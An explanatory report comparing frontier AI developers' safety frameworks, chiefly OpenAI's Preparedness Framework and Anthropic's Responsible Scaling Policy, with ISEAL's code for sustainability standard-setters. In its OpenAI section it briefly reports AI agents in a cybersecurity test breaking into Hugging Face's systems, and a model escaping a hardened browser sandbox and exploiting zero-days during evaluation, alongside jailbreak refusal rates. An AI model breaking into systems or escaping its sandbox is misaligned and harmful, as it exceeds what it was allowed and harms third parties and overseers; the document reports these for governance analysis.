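# Common requirements for AI companies' safety frameworks, compared with ISEAL's rules for sustainability standards

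## Company safety frameworks and standards for standard-setters

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over the models. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks have different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their contents also vary because each company writes its own, and several governments and international bodies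 have tried to set common requirements.

Sustainability standards faced a similar problem earlier. Many organisations wrote rules for forestry, fishing, coffee or clothing, and buyers could not easily tell a strict scheme from a lax one. ISEAL (the International Social and Environmental Accreditation and Labelling Alliance) is a membership organisation for the bodies that write such rules. It publishes a code on how they should work and has independent evaluators check whether its members follow it. Whether anyone could do the same for AI safety frameworks depends on how a framework works internally and on how many layers of checking a sustainability standard has.

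### How a framework works: one rule at OpenAI

Most frameworks center on an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain stronger protections in place before going any further. The level of ability that triggers them is called a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical capability opens a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

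OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

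At OpenAI, nearly all the steps between testing a model and acting on the results are internal. The company runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, possibly with outside experts. If it has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which matches each way the harm could occur with the safeguard meant to prevent it. The group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

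The Critical rule first became relevant in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that benchmark material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In a separate expert-led assessment, it escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

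In the same post, OpenAI judged the protections sufficient for release. Its evidence included jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The rule had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but how much of the delay came from the threshold is harder to say. OpenAI also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after a separate incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, gives both the incident and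 the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In practice, "halt" meant stopping particular pieces of work until each met the new controls, while other work on Astra continued. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, the update was still only planned.

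OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, decided what the safeguards had to achieve and judged that it had met that requirement. It did promise in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model's abilities. The safeguards may have been adequate, but outsiders still had to rely mostly on OpenAI's account to judge whether it had followed its own rule.

### Why developers write their own

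METR developed the idea in 2023, in consultation with several other parties, under the name "responsible scaling policy". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines this as a policy that specifies what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described it as a set of protocols that the company was adopting unilaterally. Most notably, Anthropic committed to pause building larger models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever its technical progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In October the British government published a list of best practices, which *Responsible Scaling*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, judged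 the most detailed official guidance then available. OpenAI published its first framework in December.

Companies wrote these documents themselves partly because nobody else was going to. METR designed the idea as a first step that worried developers could take on their own, and it expected from the start that voluntary commitments would be insufficient. Developers also had the models, and the science of testing them was young, as it still is. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be needed. An outside body would presumably have found this even harder.

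AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. Anthropic's policy, which the company calls a living document, has been through nine versions, five of them in 2026. Much of this revision may simply reflect learning, but the February 2026 rewrite changed what the company was promising. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy set out the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of AI ability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It cites a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one stops while the others carry on. OpenAI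 has a narrower clause of the same kind. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

This reasoning supports loosening one company's promise, but it equally supports requirements that apply to every company at once. Anthropic draws both conclusions. It thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. In the shorter run, it suggests, standard-setting organisations and auditors might review those arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary mechanisms. The sustainability field already has something close to this.

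The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements. One of them is California, where SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. This has produced some duplication. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework as well (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. A company may therefore have one text for its own use and another for the regulator, so a body that checks "the framework" has to specify which one it means.

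### The layers of a sustainability scheme

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is a standard-setter, an organisation that writes requirements for others to meet, in this case on how to look after a forest. A company that manages a forest and wants to sell its timber with the FSC label needs certification, and it cannot certify itself. It hires a certifier, a separate firm whose auditors visit the forest, compare what they find with the standard and issue a certificate if the company passes.

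The forest company pays the certifier, so a certifier that fails too many companies may run short of clients. Another body therefore checks that the certifier is impartial and its auditors are competent. This body's approval of the certifier is called accreditation, while certification is the certifier's judgement of the forest company. Both are part of assurance, the process that gives outsiders, such as a furniture chain buying the timber, grounds to believe that someone has met a requirement. Fransen (2015) notes in *The politics of meta-governance in transnational private sustainability governance* that standard-setters rely on outside assessors to avoid being accused of a conflict of interest.

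The FSC is a member of ISEAL, whose code covers how the FSC itself does its work. ISEAL does not inspect forests or decide how many trees a company may fell, and a forester could work under FSC rules for a whole career without hearing of it.

In the Astra episode, by contrast, OpenAI filled all three roles of forest company, standard-setter and certifier, and the closest thing to accreditation was a committee of its own board.

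### Rules for rule-makers

ISEAL's code is a meta-standard, meaning that it sets requirements for how other organisations write, check, revise and advertise their standards. Meta-governance is the broader activity of steering rule-makers through rules, checks or incentives set from above. Fransen gives the short definition used in public policy research, "the governance of governance". Meta-standards are one tool for this, and government purchasing is another. A government that sets sustainability requirements for the timber it buys gives standard-setters a financial incentive to meet them.

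Rule-makers may need steering because competing standards cause problems. According to Fransen, buyers cannot tell the labels apart, a factory may face contradictory demands, and producers in developing countries pay more to comply. Fransen also warns that standard-setters may weaken their requirements to attract firms that find strict ones costly. That last problem resembles Anthropic's collective action problem, and the pressure to weaken rules may well be stronger in AI, where the firm that bears the cost of a strict rule also writes it. But Derkx, in *Meta-governance in the Realm of Voluntary Sustainability Standards*, points out that having a variety of standards lets rules fit local circumstances, makes it harder for industry to capture the whole system, and can be a source of new ideas.

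One case that Derkx studied shows how hard the steering can be. In 2003 six organisations concerned with working conditions in clothing factories tried to bring their codes together. They produced a common draft, and wherever their codes differed they took the provision that protected workers most. But they could not agree on how to put the code into practice and verify that factories complied, or on whether it should replace their own codes or merely serve as a model. Seven brands and six factories joined a trial in Turkey. The organisations never finished the common code, although they consulted the draft when revising their own codes, and some brands adopted the draft.

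Three kinds of document can look very similar here. The FSC's forest standard sets rules for firms, ISEAL's code sets rules for standard-setters, and METR's *Common Elements* describes what AI developers already do. *Common Elements* reports, for instance, that nine of the twelve published frameworks contain capability thresholds, but this count does not oblige other developers to set them. It also reprints, for comparison, the passage of SB 53 that requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. A large developer that ignores that passage is breaking the law. METR's *Published company policies* warns that listing a framework is not an endorsement and that METR's own example drafts are not recommendations.

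The confusion is understandable because descriptions tend to become rules. GovAI observes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Some of what a few developers chose to do in 2023 is now legally expected of their competitors.

### Five questions for every case

This section uses five questions to compare instruments as different as a company policy, a summit pledge and a sustainability code. It starts with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

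1. Who writes the requirements? OpenAI does, with some borrowing. It credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for which risks to track, and notes that its two internal reports parallel Anthropic's.
2. What do they demand? A requirement can concern a result, a procedure or a disclosure, and a developer can satisfy the last of these without being any safer. OpenAI's framework has all three. The central result, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, leaves a lot to judgement.
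3. Who checks? The Safety Advisory Group does, under the leadership and the board. Outside evaluators come in when OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and suitable ones are available.
4. What follows from failure? Employees can report suspected violations, and OpenAI undertakes to investigate and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It does not spell out what that would be.
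5. How do the requirements change? OpenAI revises them and publishes a log of the changes. In the 2025 version it moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion out of the framework, on the ground that it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and made AI self-improvement a category of its own.

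## ISEAL's code and how members are checked against it

In the early 2000s, the FSC, Fairtrade's international body and several similar organisations founded ISEAL as an association for those who write sustainability standards and those who check compliance with them. EDGE Funders, a network of grant-makers, described ISEAL's members as working in sectors from forestry and agriculture to fisheries and textiles. Because its founders were standard-setters themselves, ISEAL began as a form of self-regulation, and in that respect it is a closer precedent for AI companies than a government inspectorate would be.

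The founders wanted common rules for their own conduct. ISEAL (2010) wrote of a "pressing need" for a shared understanding of good practice across the movement. It had been consulting on what this should be since 2004, when it developed its first code, on standard-setting. In the sixth version, *Setting Social and Environmental Standards* (2014), ISEAL said it wanted to improve how organisations write standards, reduce duplication between them and provide a minimum bar for judging the process. The code built on existing international rules for standards bodies, including those of the World Trade Organization, partly to keep sustainability standards from becoming needless barriers to trade.

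ISEAL then added the Impacts Code, on how a standard-setter finds out whether its standard is doing any good, and finally the Assurance Code (ISEAL, 2012), on how auditors check compliance. A standard-setter can audit carefully for years without learning whether the forests are in better shape, and its auditors can miss illegal logging even if its forestry standard is excellent.

In December 2023 ISEAL merged the three into its *Code of Good Practice for Sustainability Systems* (2023). It also added rules on claims, meaning what a scheme and its users tell the public, for instance through a label on a packet of fish. A separate good practice guide had previously covered these. According to 3BL Media's *What Does It Look Like in Practice To Credibly Manage Sustainability Claims?*, the new chapter would make standard-setters back up their claims with evidence. ISEAL (2024) notes that regulators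 and the public have been looking more closely at such claims.

### How ISEAL wrote the code

ISEAL put its code through much the same procedure it asks of its members. It held two rounds of public consultation, from September to December 2022 and from 31 May to 30 July 2023, and published logs of all the comments with a summary of each round. Before the second draft, it commissioned a review of NGOs' criticisms of sustainability schemes and interviewed people who ran schemes with unusual models. In August 2023 it gathered more comments at a workshop for producers.

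A steering group of various stakeholders oversaw the work. ISEAL's Technical Committee then recommended the final text, and the board approved it on 29 November 2023. ISEAL did slightly more than its own rules require, because under the code a merger of existing standards can count as a revision, which needs only one round of consultation.

Readers can use OpenAI's log of changes to learn what the company altered in its framework. With ISEAL's comment logs, they can also learn what other people asked for and check whether the final text includes it.

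The code took effect on 1 March 2024, and existing Code Compliant members had 18 months to adapt to it. ISEAL reviews it every four years, with the next review due by March 2028, but can make small corrections sooner. Version 1.1 has been in force since 1 September 2025 (ISEAL, 2025). According to ISEAL's announcement, it clarifies the wording on remediation (putting right harm that a scheme uncovers), replaces "data ownership" with "data rights", and revises a clause on governance policies. The Technical Committee approved the new version, and ISEAL states that members don't have to do more under it than under version 1.0.

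### A code with no environmental target

Four of the code's eight sections cover the core of a sustainability scheme: standard-setting, assurance, monitoring and learning, and claims. The other four cover what supports that core: strategy, governance, relations with stakeholders, and data.

The code governs how organisations make and run standards. It sets no level of environmental performance, and none of the eight contains a limit on pesticides, a minimum wage or a maximum catch. Each standard-setter defines the results it aims for (clause 1.1) and must then write requirements that address all of them (6.16). Clause 6.16 also says these requirements must be at least as strict as the law in the countries where the standard applies, which is the closest the code comes to an external minimum. An organisation with modest aims and good procedures can therefore pass where a more ambitious one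 with poor procedures would fail.

The Sustainable Eel Group, for example, sets a standard for businesses that fish for and trade in European eel, a species in steep decline. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, the scientific body that advises European governments on fish stocks, recommends that nobody catch any. Sustainable Eel Group's *AGM 2025 Chairmans Report* (2025) dismisses this advice as "unrealistic". The group still became Code Compliant in May 2025, because the codes do not require an evaluator to decide how many eels people should catch.

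The code is based on ten Credibility Principles, which describe a trustworthy scheme in general terms. The current principles are sustainability impacts, collaboration, value creation, measurable progress, stakeholder engagement, transparency, impartiality, reliability, truthfulness and continual improvement. ISEAL published the original set in 2013, after a year of consultation with more than 400 stakeholders.

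The principles are too broad to audit. The one on impartiality begins, "A credible sustainability system is impartial", which most organisations would claim to meet. The code turns the principles into requirements that an evaluator can check, and a column beside each clause lists the principles behind it. Impartiality, for example, is listed beside the clause requiring whoever oversees the auditors to be independent of them. Businesses and governments also use the principles directly to choose between schemes.

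ISEAL's 2013 principles included Rigour, under which standard-setters should set requirements at a level that produces measurable progress. The current set has no principle of that name, and the closest ones concern whether a scheme can measure progress and assess its users accurately. Even Rigour referred to progress towards the scheme's own objectives, so ISEAL has apparently never tried to define how demanding a standard should be in absolute terms.

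### The four parts, applied to a shrimp farm

Suppose that an organisation wants to write a standard for shrimp farms and to become Code Compliant.

An organisation setting a new standard must hold at least two rounds of public consultation (6.5). ISEAL's guidance suggests 60 days for the first and 30 for the second. After each round the organisation publishes the comments, or accurate summaries of them, and explains how it considered every material issue (6.7).

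A balanced group of stakeholders then decides on the content (6.9). For shrimp, these might be farmers, supermarkets, environmental groups and people who live near the ponds. The group aims for consensus, which ISEAL defines as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important stakeholder group. If the members cannot reach consensus, they use a decision procedure that the organisation set in advance, with thresholds that prevent any one group from controlling the result (6.10). The organisation can show that it has done this with its written procedures, the deciding body's terms of reference and membership list, and the published comments.

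Clause 6.10 would be an obstacle for AI companies because a framework that one developer writes, interprets and amends alone would not meet it, regardless of its content.

The organisation must review its standard at least every five years (6.14). Between reviews, it can make urgent changes without consulting first if it has already defined the conditions for doing so, publicly justifies the urgency and includes the change in the next consultation (6.12). ISEAL's guidance reserves this route for harm that the standard itself is causing, for example when a restriction on certain pesticides leads farmers to switch to more dangerous ones. New market conditions, or presumably a new technology, would not qualify.

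**Assurance.** The next step is to check whether the farms meet the standard. The code lets the organisation choose the method, but the organisation must document why that method suits the risks involved and the claims it wants to allow (7.1). It may do the checking itself if it takes measures against the conflict of interest, such as publishing an oversight body's findings (7.20).

In every case, someone other than the auditor who visited the farm must review the findings and decide whether it passes (7.17), and whoever oversees the auditing firms must be independent of them (7.19). When an auditor finds a breach, the farm needs a deadline for fixing it, and the organisation must have defined what happens if the farm does not (7.9). For an evaluation, the organisation would show its audit methods, decision rules and contracts with auditors. It must also publish a list of current clients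 and those withdrawn from the scheme in the past five years (7.23), so that a supermarket can look up a supplier.

**Monitoring and learning.** The organisation has to study whether its standard works, whether it has unintended bad effects and whether it contributes to the promised results, among other topics. This is needed because a farm may pass every audit while the mangroves around it keep disappearing. The organisation must publish at least one output on each topic every five years (5.2). Some of this research has to address causation, since certified farms may look better than others only because better farms applied.

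Each published study must describe negative findings as well as positive ones, along with the limits of its method (5.3). A study that finds no benefit does not breach the code. Every two years the organisation also publishes a summary of what it has learned and a response from management on what it will change (5.7).

**Claims.** The label on the shrimp has to match what the auditors checked. If they checked only water pollution, the packet cannot suggest that the workers earn a living wage (8.2). The organisation, or a partner acting for it, approves each client's use of its claims (8.5). It must also watch for misuse, give the public a way to report it, and make sure that suspended and former clients have stopped using the label (8.7). The evidence would be its list of permitted claims, its register of approved users and its procedure for dealing with misuse.

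### From joining to Code Compliant status

ISEAL has two levels of membership. An organisation first joins as a Community Member. To do so, it must meet the entry requirements, agree to a code of conduct and apply by a deadline. ISEAL set two deadlines for 2026. It also has a policy for refusing applicants. According to ISEAL's *Our membership*, Community Members submit annual progress reports and improvement plans, and must have a monitoring and evaluation system within three years.

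ISEAL's *Membership* describes Community Members as committed to continual improvement and reserves Code Compliant status for members that adhere to its codes. Community Members have not yet been found to follow the code. They include the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets rules for companies' climate targets, and the Mining Association of Canada, an industry body.

The route to the second level has these steps:

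1. **Application.** A Community Member can apply once it has been in good standing for at least 12 months. ISEAL provides checklists in which the member records how it meets each requirement. The member pays a fee for the compliance programme on top of its membership fees.
2. **Independent evaluation.** ISEAL hires an outside evaluator, who reviews the member's documents.
3. **Decision.** The evaluator decides whether the member complies. If the member disputes a finding, ISEAL's Membership Committee handles the dispute.
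4. **Correction.** The member must fix any breaches within a set time, and information about the improvements becomes public.
5. **Upkeep.** The member keeps the status through regular further evaluations, for which ISEAL has a separate procedure. In between, it must notify ISEAL of significant changes in its operations.

In the second step, ISEAL hires the evaluator, whereas a forest company seeking ordinary certification hires its own certifier. ISEAL's evaluator therefore does not risk losing a client by failing a member. This removes only part of the conflict of interest, since ISEAL still collects fees from the members it might have to suspend.

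Document review is cheaper than fieldwork and suits a code that consists largely of procedures, but it also limits what an evaluator can find out. An evaluator can read the rule that auditors must follow at a shrimp farm, and perhaps some of their reports, but does not visit the farm to see whether they follow it.

A Code Compliant member may advertise that status if it follows ISEAL's guide to permitted claims. However, in a disclaimer at the front of the ISEAL Code, ISEAL accepts no responsibility towards anyone who relies on its evaluations, unless it has agreed to do so in writing.

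ISEAL can suspend the status if a member does not comply, misses its evaluation deadlines or falls out of good standing as a Community Member. A suspended member must stop claiming the status. If the member does not provide enough evidence that it has dealt with the problem, ISEAL withdraws the status.

### The Aluminium Stewardship Initiative

The Aluminium Stewardship Initiative, whose members include producers and users of aluminium, sets standards for the industry and runs a certification programme. Independent evaluators assessed its system against the three older codes, and the ISEAL Board announced the initiative's recognition in December 2019.

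According to the Aluminium Stewardship Initiative's *ISEAL Code Compliant member*, the status gives the Initiative the right to call itself Code Compliant, in terms that ISEAL has agreed, and to take part in ISEAL's governance. The organisations that ISEAL evaluates therefore help to run it. This follows from ISEAL's origins as an association and probably makes members more willing to accept its rules, but it would look odd in a regulator.

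For a car maker that buys certified aluminium, the status is evidence that the Initiative consulted people when it wrote its standard and has a proper system for checking smelters. ISEAL's evaluator has no part in writing the standard or certifying smelters, so the car maker has to read the Initiative's standard to find out how much carbon dioxide a certified smelter may emit, and check the certificate to find out whether a particular smelter meets the standard.

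The Initiative was still on ISEAL's list of Code Compliant members in June 2026. To stay on the list, it must also satisfy the merged code, for example by showing that it monitors misuse of its claims. ISEAL previously covered this monitoring in its guide.

### How the Sustainable Eel Group lost its status

The Sustainable Eel Group decided to seek ISEAL membership in 2016, became a Community Member in 2019 and gained Code Compliant status in May 2025, which it kept for about four months. The group called gaining the status "a very important milestone" when it announced the news in June (Sustainable Eel Group, 2025).

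The trouble started when the group drafted a fast-track procedure for glass eel fisheries, which catch young eels as they arrive from the sea. Some of the fisheries' certificates had expired before the 2025/26 season, and the procedure would have given those fisheries temporary "Conditional Certificates". The group never put it into effect, but later acknowledged that the draft had departed from the group's own procedures, which did comply with ISEAL's code.

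On 5 September 2025 the group sent out a final consultation draft on managing the coming season, and on the same day somebody complained to ISEAL. Eleven days later ISEAL suspended the group's Code Compliant status and Community Membership.

The two sides describe the reasons differently. ISEAL said in its public notice that the Sustainable Eel Group had not promptly told ISEAL about legal proceedings or other changes that could affect its reputation or that of the membership, about a significant change in its operations, or about its failure to keep to the code. According to the group, the suspension letter alleged "widespread system failure", and ISEAL had neither investigated nor asked for information first. If that is accurate, ISEAL gave up some fairness to act quickly. A complaint also raised an issue that the scheduled evaluation, completed only months before, could not have caught,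 because it concerned what the group was planning to do next.

In October ISEAL accepted a plan to reinstate the Sustainable Eel Group, with conditions. The group said on its website that it had to review its governance and decision-making, audit a year of its supply chain, and be evaluated against version 1.1 of the code. It expected this to take six to twelve months.

In 2026 the Sustainable Eel Group decided to leave the ISEAL route. With a new version of its standard, planned for October 2026, it chose an accreditation structure based on ISO 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products. The group presents this as an equally independent form of recognition, but ISO 17065 sets requirements for the certifiers who audit eel businesses. It does not replace ISEAL's rules on how the group itself consults people and makes decisions.

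The group's stated reason was that ISEAL's procedures for review and amendment were too slow for a trade in which regulations, market conditions and traceability requirements keep changing. This explanation is convenient, and the announcement does not mention the suspension. Still, the complaint deserves some weight, because AI developers could make it with more justification. Consultation alone, at 60 days and then another 30, would have taken longer than the time between OpenAI's first public warning about Astra and the model's release.

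Suspensions seem to be rare. The eel group's suspension was the only current one on ISEAL's list, and ISEAL had not withdrawn any member's status in the previous three years. GoodWeave, which certifies carpets made without child labour, voluntarily gave up Code Compliant status in February 2025 but remained a Community Member. Three other organisations chose to leave ISEAL entirely between January 2024 and December 2025.

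### Where things stand in 2026

ISEAL paused its regular evaluations while members adapted to the merged code. In the meantime, it set up a self-assessment process and invited Community Members that wanted the status to apply for pilot evaluations. Evaluations that began before March 2024 could continue under the old procedure. ISEAL planned to restart regular evaluations in the last quarter of 2025, using version 1.1.

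Whether it did so on schedule is unclear. The eel group said it was being evaluated against version 1.1 as part of its reinstatement, so the new process was at least available. But in July 2026 ISEAL still stated in its overview of the code that Code Compliant organisations "currently meet" the three older codes, and still described the 18-month transition in the present tense, although it had ended the previous September.

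Membership has hardly changed since the end of 2024, when ISEAL counted 49 Community Members and 19 Code Compliant members. It counted 47 Community Members a year later, and its directory again listed 47 in mid-2026, of which 20 were Code Compliant. These 20 include several of the best-known labels, such as the FSC, Fairtrade International, the Rainforest Alliance and the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies wild fisheries.

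According to the directory, all 20 hold the status because they passed evaluations against the older codes. In mid-2026, a buyer could learn from the directory that a member had passed the old codes and committed to the new one, but not whether an evaluator had checked the member against the new one yet.

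## What ISEAL has and has not achieved

ISEAL has persuaded some of the best-known sustainability labels to adopt common rules and let an outsider check whether they comply. Before using its method as a yardstick for AI, we need to know whether this has improved the labels' standards or only the way those standards are written. Researchers have compared ISEAL with similar bodies, studied its rivals, asked one standard-setter how the codes affected its work, and traced who influences the text of a standard. Most of this research covers the three older codes.

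### Four attempts at coordination

*Elaborating global private meta-governance* (Derkx and Glasbergen, 2014) compares four initiatives that tried to bring order to competing standards. One covered working conditions in clothing factories, one organic farming and one tourism, while ISEAL worked across sectors. Derkx did the research in 2009 and 2010, using documents and interviews with people directly involved, and describes the cases at more length in a discussion paper. This method is good for finding out why a negotiation stalled but weaker for judging success, because the interviewees had a stake in the answer.

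The clothing initiative tried to do too much in too little time, and it never finished its common code. The heads of the six organisations took nearly every decision themselves, and it could take months to get them together. Campaign groups and business-friendly bodies also found it hard to cooperate. Assessors finished their first round of visits to the Turkish factories only about six months before the project ended, which left the factories little time to fix the problems found. When the assessors returned, they found minor improvements in some factories.

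In organic farming, exporters faced more than a hundred private standards and certifiers, plus a growing number of national regulations. Two UN agencies and the international federation of organic movements set up a task force in 2003. Its members, many of them civil servants, took part as individuals, which let them speak freely. Over almost six years they produced a set of minimum requirements for certifiers and a guide for judging whether two differently worded standards are equivalent. The European Commission cited both in its import guidelines, but few other regulators or standard-setters adopted them. The informality that had helped the discussions hindered adoption, because most of the civil servants were fairly junior and none had been speaking for a ministry.

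The Rainforest Alliance began work in 2000 on a body that would accredit certifiers of sustainable tourism. It planned to start accrediting in 2006, but in 2008 there was still no international baseline standard to build on. Derkx attributes the delay mainly to a lack of interest from tourists and businesses. A separate partnership, convened by the United Nations Foundation and several large companies, published criteria for sustainable tourism in October 2008, and these soon became the international reference. The two efforts merged in 2010 to form a council, which used ISEAL's rules on fair and inclusive standard-setting instead of writing its own.

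ISEAL had its greatest effect through its code on standard-setting. Many organisations changed how they write and revise standards to comply with it, and outsiders came to regard those that complied as more credible. ISEAL also helped more than 50 new standard-setters avoid common mistakes. Many others that asked for its advice concluded that the world did not need another standard. ISEAL was less successful at getting members to work together on practical projects, and its codes on impacts and assurance were still too new for Derkx to assess.

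Derkx found that where groups of standard-setters reached agreement in voluntary talks, they produced strict reference standards, even though such talks might be expected to settle on whatever the least demanding participant will accept. But the participants were mostly front-runners that had chosen to take part, so the finding may not hold for a group that includes reluctant members.

### Competing meta-governors

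In a study of coffee and cocoa, Fransen found four other bodies doing similar work to ISEAL in trying to coordinate standards, each for different backers. The study drew on policy documents, professional conferences and 35 interviews, most held between 2011 and 2013.

| Meta-governor | Main backers | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| ISEAL | Standard-setters | Codes on how to write and run a standard |
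| Common Code for the Coffee Community (4C) | Coffee roasters, with Germany's development agency | A minimum standard for coffee growers |
| European Committee for Standardization (CEN) | National standards bodies and, reportedly, chocolate brands | A minimum standard for cocoa |
| Dutch Sustainable Trade Initiative (IDH) | Food brands, charities and the Dutch government | Funding, and talks on reducing overlap between standards |
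| Global Social Compliance Programme | Large retailers, including Walmart and Carrefour | Scores comparing each standard with a reference text |

Food brands had promised to buy much more certified coffee and cocoa, partly because they feared supplies would run short. They therefore needed many more farmers to qualify quickly and cheaply. 4C gave them a baseline standard, a set of minimum requirements intended as a first step towards stricter certification. By 2009 Tchibo and Nestlé had adopted it on a large scale, and more than 500,000 tons of coffee had been verified under it. The worldwide totals for the more demanding Utz and Fairtrade labels were 306,000 and 165,000 tons.

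These figures do not show what the growers would have done without 4C. Some might have met a stricter standard, and others none. A baseline can improve the worst farms, but it can also give brands a cheap alternative to the better labels. People in the coffee trade disagreed about which of these 4C was doing.

ISEAL admitted 4C as a member but opposed a European standard for sustainable cocoa. Denmark's standards body proposed the standard in 2011 on the ground that none existed, although Utz and Fairtrade both already certified sustainable cocoa. ISEAL lobbied publicly against the plan, arguing that the new standard would be less strict than existing ones and would confuse consumers. CEN went ahead in 2012, and ISEAL and its members then joined the consultation to at least influence the text. Fransen reads the episode partly as ISEAL defending its own territory. That may be right, but ISEAL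 could also have been right that the standard would be less strict.

Brands also thought ISEAL was too slow in reducing duplicate audits. An IDH representative told Fransen that the solution was to put the standard-setters in a room, "lock the door, and not let them out until they agree". IDH had some leverage to do this because it was funding Utz and had received 105 million euros from the Dutch government, which companies were to match.

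The retailers' programme scored standards against one another, which ISEAL could not easily do because it depends on its members, and they object to rankings. When a German magazine judged Fairtrade fairer than its competitors, ISEAL members issued a joint statement rejecting the comparison. Campaigners pointed to inconsistencies in what the retailers' reference text said about unions, wages and working hours, and its requirements for auditing were less specific than ISEAL's. The retailers proposed a partnership that would have put every ISEAL member through the scoring. ISEAL declined, and later agreed only that both would take their initial data on standards from the same source.

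Standard-setters now had to satisfy several bodies that judged them by different criteria. One standard-setter told Fransen that answering requests for comparisons "drains resources", and worried that a competitor might gain an advantage by giving false information. Fransen concludes that private meta-governance can reproduce the lack of coordination it is meant to fix. The study documents duplicated work and weaker alternatives, but it does not show that any standard-setter lowered its requirements in response. It also describes the rivals as they were around 2013.

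### How the codes affected one standard-setter

The Alliance for Water Stewardship sets an international standard for responsible water use. *How private meta-governance helps standard-setting partnerships deliver* (Mundle, Beisheim and Berger, 2017) examines how ISEAL's three codes influenced the Alliance, drawing on documents, interviews and observation of the organisation at work. The paper distinguishes between measures that help a standard-setter do its job and measures that ensure it has done so.

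The interviewees said ISEAL's help had strengthened the standard and the organisation's structures and processes, while the checks had improved internal governance and given the Alliance credibility. They also confirmed that an inclusive process, a standard adapted to local conditions and an established system for managing compliance were important.

An organisation found the checks helpful and not merely a burden, which is useful to know. However, the people who expressed this view gain standing if others respect ISEAL's codes. Their views are evidence about how the Alliance works, but provide little evidence about the condition of any river.

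### Who comments, and which comments change the text

Standard-setters publish the comments they receive, so researchers can check what happens to them. In *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards*, Van der Ven (2022) gathered 7,945 comments on eight standards, covering products from farmed trout to jewellery. The six organisations that set these standards, including the Alliance for Water Stewardship and the Aluminium Stewardship Initiative, followed a procedure much like the one ISEAL recommends.

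Two research assistants sorted the comments by author and purpose, then compared each one with the next version of the standard. They recorded a change if the relevant passage was marked as revised, or if it now used the comment's wording or expressed its full meaning. This method shows that a change matches a comment, but it cannot prove that the comment caused the change.

Businesses and their associations wrote 39% of all comments, and NGOs wrote 11%. Another 40% came from people the researchers could not classify, mostly because they were anonymous. Businesses and their associations wrote two-thirds of the comments with an identifiable author.

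Only about 8% of comments led to a visible change, and the rate depended on what the comment asked for. Standard-setters acted on 28% of requests to weaken a requirement, 14% of requests to clarify the wording, and 8% of requests to strengthen a requirement. They also received more requests to weaken than to strengthen, so they made 240 changes that weakened requirements and 42 that strengthened them.

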